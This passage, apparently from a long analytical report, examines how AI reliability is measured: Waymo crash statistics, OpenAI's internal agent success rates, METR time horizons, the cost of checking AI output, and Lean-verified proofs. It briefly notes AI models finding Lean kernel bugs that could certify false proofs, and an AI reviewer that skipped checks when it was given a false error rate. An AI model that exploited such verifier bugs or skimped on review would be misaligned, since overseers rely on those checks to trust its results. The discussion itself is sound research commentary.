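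Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, published such a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The Waymo crash reports came from a federal database to which companies must report, and the human crash rates came from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. The researchers matched the human rates to Waymo's by area, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than expected at the human rate. At intersections, they had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles in which anyone reported an injury. Waymo later reported reductions of 91% for serious-injury crashes and 80% for crashes with any injury, over about 96 million miles up to June 2025.

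The rule for counting failures needs the most care. Companies have to report even small bumps, while human drivers often settle those between themselves, so a count of all crashes would make people look much safer than they are. The researchers therefore compared only crashes serious enough for both to report, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. Some bias against Waymo remains, since the US road safety regulator estimates that about a third of human injury crashes never reach the police. The count also ignores blame, so a Waymo car hit from behind at a red light counts the same as one that caused the crash.

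"Human driver" here means the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A definition that required AI to drive as safely as a sober, attentive adult would be stricter, and Waymo's percentages don't measure how far its cars would exceed that standard.

Deaths are too rare to compare at these distances. Driving in the United States causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would cause only about one death over the 96 million miles in Waymo's figures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

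Waymo's cars also make mistakes together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked streets, while most human drivers took turns. The same month, Waymo recalled the software in its fleet of about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but they do so for separate reasons and can't all be corrected with a software update.

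## Success rates on real delegated work

Few employers keep records of failed work as good as police records of crashes. AI companies come closest, because they can study what their researchers ask AI agents to do and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI published such figures in 2026, which readers can use to check one of the company's own milestone claims.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached it. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and handles well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives a task length but no success rate, and it doesn't limit how much direction the system may need. OpenAI also gives no success rate for its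 next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision.

Someone who thinks one success is enough could accept the claim after a single three-day task, but someone who wants an intern that a team can rely on would ask how often such tasks succeed and how much help they need. OpenAI's post gives partial data on help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described those hours as the time the agents took.

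### How OpenAI counted successes

The September figures come from the coding agents that OpenAI's research staff use every day. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the data cover most but not all of their agent use. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time, a proxy for difficulty, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July.

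OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change a success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the published rate would be 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear tasks are probably the more open-ended ones, and METR found in November that models do worse on open-ended work, so the published rates may be somewhat too high.

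On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with new figures and an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
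| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, or watching for problems while a new model is being trained. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Agents would narrowly miss a milestone that required 80% success at monitoring, though the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the result as a triumph.

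The average success rate over all kinds of work therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents with these success rates would complete 38.5% of them. If half were monitoring, they would complete 52%, with no improvement at either kind of task. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which reported in September that the use of agents to monitor runs had increased notably between January and August. But it also reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the average down. OpenAI warned in November that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the comparison.

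### The intern at 50% and at 80%

Fitting METR's curve to the November figures gives rough time horizons. The fit uses the geometric midpoints of the two groups, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, as typical task lengths. In October, the odds of failure were 54/46, or 1.17, at the shorter length and 65/35, or 1.86, at the longer one. Doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by 1.58, which gives a slope *b* of log₂ 1.58, or 0.66. The table extends this curve to other lengths and does the same for March.

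| Without human intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |
| Success on a task of three working days (24 hours) | 3% | 17% |

If the intern has to work alone, it would finish about one in six tasks that take a few days, which meets neither a 50% nor an 80% standard. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

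A curve based on only two data points is unreliable, and the 80% horizon lies far below the shortest task in either group. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the October 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be about ten minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes over the same range, so it is a much safer estimate.

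OpenAI's definition allows human direction, though, so successes with help might count. If more than half of successes in the four-to-eight-hour group involved an intervention, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply a total success rate above 70%. This estimate combines figures from two reports with different methods, and agents may have needed less help by October than earlier in the year. Still, whether the same agents pass a 50% threshold could depend on whether successes with help count.

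Few people would hold a human intern to the stricter rule, since a good intern checks with a supervisor before doing anything drastic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. If the engineer's answer counted as an intervention, Claude would have failed to work alone, although most managers would want an employee to do the same. A milestone that says "without intervention" needs to distinguish approving an agent's action from rescuing the agent.

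Agents that fail at half of their longer tasks can still be very useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents may have exaggerated. But researchers who value agents this highly evidently don't need them to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take hours.

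### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

OpenAI's figures look modest beside METR's horizons. In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam explained in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) why he doubted that AI was about to improve itself explosively. Two months later, Naam used the companies' internal data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

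The comparison needs a benchmark horizon for each company's models. Naam takes estimates that start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, and converts that number into a METR-style time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the resulting horizons are many times longer than those inside the companies:

| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
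|---|---|---|
| ECI estimates for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two multiples gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes on METR's curve for October, so Naam's low estimate seems a fair reading of the company's data.

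Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

Naam attributes this to benchmark designers choosing clear-cut tasks, because a program has to be able to mark each one as passed or failed. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has risen more slowly than the benchmark trend. If so, forecasters who extend benchmark trends to predict when AI will reach a milestone in real work will give dates that are too early, and the error will grow the further ahead they look.

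### How much of the gap the replies explain

The 26.7 hours on the benchmark side is an extrapolation. It is comparable to OpenAI's 12 minutes only if it is an 80% horizon, but the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues at METR measured for public models in November was 27 hours at 50%. Depending on the slope, that implies an 80% horizon of two to seven hours, which would be 10 to 35 times OpenAI's figure. The multiples above 100 therefore come from forecasts and conversions, while METR's measurements support a gap of the size in the table's first row or smaller.

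Critics of Naam suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the estimate for the leading models is much further from the internal data than the estimates for matching models are, but it can't explain the multiples of 33 and 41, which already compare matching models. Anthropic has published less detailed data. Its main measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can't be converted into a success rate because it doesn't show how many tasks Claude tried and failed.

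METR studied Anthropic separately and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Naam calls irresponsible. Even the full evidence would concern the pace of progress, which doesn't establish how often AI succeeds at long tasks, because an AI can speed up a laboratory while failing most of those it receives.

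Another reply is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data that someone has deleted. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a log of real requests includes them. If 10% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. Impossible requests could therefore lower the measured horizon by a factor of two or three, but not more unless they are very common. OpenAI could estimate how common they are by asking colleagues to attempt a sample of the failed requests.

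Whose time is measured may matter more. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, but if its estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, the two scales are very different. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Dividing METR's implied 80% horizon of two to seven hours by those factors gives a range of 7 to 84 minutes for insiders, which includes OpenAI's 12 to 16 minutes. METR's factors come from only a few repairs, so they don't prove that the difference in whose time is measured explains the gap, but they do make the gap alone weak evidence that METR's measurements are wrong.

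For anyone forecasting a date, the slower growth is the more important part of Naam's case, and a fixed conversion between insiders and newcomers can't explain it. The changing mix of requests is a better reply. People tend to give an assistant harder work as it improves, and if OpenAI's researchers did so, the success rate at a given length would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The mix can also make the success rate rise faster than ability, because researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the others. OpenAI could separate changes in the requests from changes in ability by giving its October models the requests that researchers made in March.

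The slow growth is also specific to the 80% horizon. In OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's November update, and a shift towards harder requests could plausibly explain the difference. METR's published 80% horizons also lagged in late 2025, partly because of the shape of its curve. Naam's evidence is therefore a stronger reason for caution about forecasts of reliable AI workers than about milestones that require success half the time.

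### When people judge the work

Part of the gap probably comes from how success is judged. In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Code written by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff judged that none of the passing code was ready for the projects to accept as it stood. It often did what the task required but lacked tests or documentation, or was badly written.

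The agent in that study is old by late-2026 standards, and current agents surely write better code. But the study shows how a benchmark with automatic tests can count work as a success when a colleague would consider it a first draft. OpenAI's classifier may make the same mistake. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment, even as measured success rates rose.

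The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, relies entirely on human judgment. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Reviewers compare an agent's finished files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those agents predate OpenAI's October data by a year, so the figure doesn't show what agents could do by the end of 2026. The rate was low because the test required complete, professional work in fields where no program could check the agent's output for errors.

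METR also relied more on human judgment in its November update. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Developers find it much harder to train a model to choose a good research direction than to write code that passes tests, because the results of a research choice may take months to appear.

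OpenAI's intern claim avoids this difficulty by covering only "well-defined" tasks. Its September post said that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. This division of work may be changing. The staff interviewed for the November report said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

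## When checking can stand in for reliability

OpenAI's researchers keep giving agents tasks of several hours, although agents working alone fail at more than half of them. That makes sense if checking a result takes much less time than producing it, because the researcher can discard the failures, keep the successes and still save time. The lowest acceptable success rate depends on how long a check takes and how many errors it misses.

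### The break-even success rate

Suppose a company pays $400 for the time a programmer needs to repair a software fault. An AI attempt costs $10, and the programmer then spends $50 worth of time checking the result. If the repair is bad, the programmer does the job from scratch. Let *p* be the AI's success rate, *c* the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of a check and *H* the cost of the person's own work. Trying the AI first costs, on average,

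*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*

because the company pays for the attempt and the check every time, but for the programmer's own repair only when the attempt fails. This is less than *H* when

*p* > (*c* + *v*)/*H*

With these prices the threshold is 60/400, or 15%. If checking costs $300, perhaps because the programmer has to work through the AI's changes line by line, the threshold rises to 78%. METR remarks that some tasks need a success rate of 98%, which in this formula would mean that an attempt and a check together cost $392 of the $400.

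After a failure, the company can try the AI again. If attempts are independent, the same threshold applies each time, and an AI with a 50% success rate and a $50 check costs $120 per good repair. But failures tend to recur. An AI like GPT-5 near its time horizon always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third, and half the time on the rest. Its first attempt succeeds 50% of the time, a second attempt after a failure only 17%, and a third after two failures only 10%. With a threshold of 15%, the company should try the AI twice and then give the fault to the programmer.

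### Errors that the check misses

The formula so far assumes that the check catches every bad repair. Let *m* be the share of bad repairs that it misses, and *D* the damage each of those does. Trying the AI first then costs

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)((1 − *m*)*H* + *mD*)

because a bad repair costs the company either a fresh repair or, if nobody notices, the damage. The table shows the success rate the AI needs to break even when a check costs $50.

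| Damage from a missed error | Check misses 1% of errors | Check misses 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15% | 15% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 31% | 75% |
| $100,000 | 76% | 97% |

In the bottom row, the prices of the attempt and the check hardly matter. These figures assume that the programmer's own repairs are always sound, which is too generous to the programmer. If 5% of those repairs contained a $10,000 mistake, the 75% in the table would fall to 54%.

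Reviewers can catch more errors by spending longer, so *v* and *m* depend on each other. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. A sensible reviewer stops when the chance that an error remains is so small that another minute of looking isn't worth it. That happens at

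remaining error rate = *κ*/(*D* − *R*)

where *D* is now the damage in minutes of work and *R* is the time needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds. If *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *D* is 600, the reviewer should stop at 0.85%. For drafts that are wrong 10% of the time, this takes about 12 minutes of checking, and for drafts that are wrong 1% of the time, less than a minute. In both cases 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. Until the AI's error rate falls below that level, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate.

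If the error rate is below 0.85%, the reviewer should stop checking altogether. Lijo calculates that to establish a rate that low, people must first check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. The drafts have to come from the same kind of work, so a company can't use a benchmark's error rate instead.

### When a program can check the proof

Checking is closest to free in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. If each attempt costs $10 and one in 100 succeeds, a proof costs about $1,000, and nobody has to read the 99 failures. Pass@k is the right measure of an AI that writes Lean proofs, because it assumes perfect checking and the kernel's checking is nearly perfect.

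noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) shows how cheap this can be. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, and put the computing cost of all ten at about $2,000.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into code by hand, which took far more work than finding a human referee. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

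Claude could write a proof that long because Lean checks each intermediate result separately, so an agent can repair a mistake before building on it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, so a referee reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months.

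The people who maintain Lean and its library of standard mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original.

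### Who checks the statement

A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A different mistake in the statement could make a famous problem trivial to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can also redefine the whole numbers, so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

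Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required people to read just as little. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line goal, while Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. An error in an intermediate statement doesn't matter if the final proof still passes the checker, so a person has to understand only the goal and the definitions it uses.

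Those definitions can be long. Mathlib lacks many of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, and one formal version of the conjecture's statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and as of 12 November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

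Readers can also mistake what a formal proof covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A forecaster who counted all 290 as machine-checked successes would overstate the number by about 15%.

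The checkers also have faults. In September, Trail of Bits used a bug in how Lean handles text to write a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug made two ways of computing the same thing give different answers, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on the extra assumption that Lean's compiler is correct, which appears when a user has Lean list the proof's assumptions.

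In 2026, AI models found bugs in the kernel too. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes the response, which included encouraging people to write more independent checkers (there are now 36) and building one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. That checker and others accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

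So *v* isn't zero even here, but it grows with the length of the statement, while the time needed to read a proof grows with the length of the proof. The cryptography company Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* puts the human time at one to two times what it took to write the original paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of that time went into reviewing statements and definitions.

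Programmers can use the same method if someone first writes down exactly what a program must do. Most software has no such statement, so programmers rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

### When only an expert can judge

Lawyers, engineers and financial analysts have no automatic checker like a proof assistant's kernel. An expert has to read the contract or report carefully, which takes a large part of the time needed to write it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for 220 of the benchmark's tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, worth $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review an AI's version.

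Their model applies the break-even formula to measured values. An expert tries the AI, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the AI's version isn't good enough. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and cost less than a dollar, so the threshold is (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28%, for saving time and about 24% for saving money. "Good enough" means that another expert preferred the AI's version to a human professional's. The table gives speed and cost compared with an unaided expert, and figures below 1 mean that using the AI was slower or more expensive.

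| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed without review | Speed, one try | Speed, retrying until good | Cheaper by, one try | Cheaper by, retrying until good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

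GPT-4o falls below the threshold, so using it wastes the expert's time, and o4-mini barely clears it. GPT-5 has a 90-fold advantage in raw speed, but using it saves about 11% of the expert's hours. The figures for retrying assume that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which is too optimistic if failures recur. Patwardhan and colleagues think it is too harsh, because a professional would adjust the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

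The one-try figures are probably too low for a different reason, which is that a report can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to an expert's, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often called it acceptable but weaker. If reviewers redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18% of all tasks, they would be roughly 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

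As long as people review everything, better AI can't raise the speedup much further. Lijo points out that even a model that never failed would leave the expert with 109 minutes of review and a few minutes of waiting, so the speedup can't exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6. This limit applies to the models of late 2026 as well as to GPT-5, and only faster or less frequent reviews would raise it.

GDPval's model also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. About 3% of GPT-5's losing work was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, which is nearly 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, a cost of about $30,000 per missed catastrophe would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left such costs out. They found that two experts comparing the same pair of documents agreed only 71% of the time, so it isn't always clear what counts as an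 error in this kind of work.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

GDPval's savings are calculated, whereas METR measured the whole process in an experiment, including the time people spent writing instructions, waiting and checking. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

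The break-even formula suggests one reason. People who know a project well do its tasks quickly, so *H* is small, while checking whether an AI's code fits the project still takes time. If a developer who could do a task in an hour spends 20 minutes on prompting and checking, the AI has to succeed a third of the time to break even.

Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that "19% slower" is one of several fair summaries. The 19% describes the typical task, whereas total hours rose by 24%. With a stricter method for small samples, the range of plausible values for the slowdown just includes zero. Because each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

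METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Unlike the first trial, the results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI made developers faster. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

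METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which makes it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

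Developers seem to have some sense of which tasks are worth handing to AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample and by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. The break-even rule applies to each task separately, so an AI with a low average success rate can still save time if people know when to use it.

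People are worse at judging how much AI helps overall. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Timing a task doesn't show how many mistakes got through. After using AI, developers in METR's first trial spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing problems that reviewers had found, compared with 9.7 minutes when they hadn't used it. Lijo notes that the difference could be due to chance.

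An experiment with business consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also got a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate to get a break-even time of about 48 minutes per extra error for both groups. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could find and undo a wrong answer faster than that. The model is old, but people probably trust plausible answers from newer models too.

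People also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in 100 did. If reviewers of AI work behaved the same way, cutting the AI's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce undetected errors from 3.5% to 0.3% of all work, a 12-fold improvement instead of a 50-fold one. Tiredness adds to this. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps noticed fewer of them after the first half hour.

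AI reviewers can be overconfident, even though they don't get bored. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs written by another model, after planting a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in a brief. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, it checked thoroughly and no wrong figure got through. When they falsely gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it skipped those lines.

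### Whether checking counts against the AI

Forecasters defining a milestone can judge the joint work of the AI and the person checking it. An AI then "can do" financial analysis if an analyst working with it produces work as good as an analyst's alone, at lower cost. OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern takes this approach, because the intern works under human direction. Forecasters can also count every hour of checking against the AI. The Automated Coder definition does this implicitly, because a company that has laid off all its software engineers has none left to check the code.

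The case for counting the joint result is that employers already review human work. GDPval counts 109 minutes of review for the AI's work but none for the human expert's, which a supervisor would often check too. If that check also took 109 minutes, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.6x to 4.5x. Some forecasts also depend on the joint result. To predict when AI will speed up drug discovery or AI research, a forecaster needs to know how much good work gets done, and who checked it matters much less.

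A forecast of job losses has to include the hours people spend checking the AI's work. On GDPval's figures, work that used to occupy 100 experts would still occupy 89 if they tried GPT-5 once per task, or 72 if they kept retrying. A flawless AI would still need 28 experts if every output went through the same review. A forecaster who counted what the AI and the experts produced together could say that the AI had matched the experts, even though most of them still had jobs.

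In mathematics, the choice between the two definitions makes little difference. Certifying the Riemann proof took people a day, and much of that work was running programs. Even a forecaster who counted all those hours against the AI would conclude that checking had taken far less work than proving.

For expert-judged work, a definition can settle the matter by limiting human time. It might require that people spend no more than 10% of the hours the work takes now, and that the finished work contain no more errors than people's own. On GDPval's figures, even a flawless AI would meet this only if people reviewed no more than about 37% of its output. A company using the AI would have to know that the other 63% was safe to use unread, which requires checking hundreds of drafts for each kind of work.

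## Cheaper than a human worker

Some milestone definitions require the AI to cost about the same as a human worker or less, because limiting the hours people spend checking its work doesn't limit the cost of the AI itself. Programmers who charge $400 to fix a bug won't lose their jobs to an AI that fixes it unsupervised for $5,000.

### How definitions word the cost clause

The best-known cost condition comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues have run since 2016. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They ask respondents when such machines will be feasible, not when employers will adopt them. In the late 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047.

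The definition is strict because it requires an AI to be both better and cheaper than human workers. An AI lawyer that is better than human lawyers but costs twice as much doesn't meet it. Neither does one that is exactly as good and costs a thousandth as much, even though law firms would presumably adopt it immediately.

Google DeepMind uses looser wording in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on which model abilities require extra safeguards. The 2025 version sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at "comparable all-inclusive costs". "Comparable" allows the AI to cost somewhat more than the team, and "all-inclusive" presumably covers computing, failed runs and supervision.

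A cost clause in a safety policy can delay the warning. If an AI could do the team's work at five times the team's cost, a company that couldn't hire more good researchers might pay for it, and its research would speed up before the AI reached the threshold. The framework partly covers this case with a separate threshold, with no cost clause, for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress.

ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles that most people find easy, limits how much entries can spend on computing. In 2024, the cap for its public leaderboard was $10,000. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cap that December, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The contest's target was 85%, so o3 reached it only if the cap didn't apply. With the extra computing, o3 reportedly cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while the organizers had paid people about $5. For the 2025 contest, they set a limit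 of about 42 cents a puzzle, far less than they had paid people.

Early forecasts treated the price of computing as most of the problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching a human brain would take about 100 trillion calculations per second, and that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019. Moravec was roughly right about the hardware, since graphics cards costing somewhat more than $1,000 came close to 100 trillion calculations per second in the early 2020s. But fast hardware also needs a capable model before it can do a person's job. Cotra's 2020 forecast was based on the price of training an AI rather than running one. It gave a median of around 2050 for when somebody could afford the computing needed to train a model that would transform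 the economy.

Other prominent definitions have no cost clause. OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't mention price, and neither does a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first general AI system, which requires the AI to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. METR's time horizons have no cost limit either. In a July note, METR (2026) acknowledged that its method doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on tokens, the word fragments companies charge for when a model reads or writes. According to METR, this matters little if extra spending stops improving an agent's results at a small fraction of what a person would cost, but a lot if it still improves them when the agent costs as much as a person.

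### What the comparison has to include

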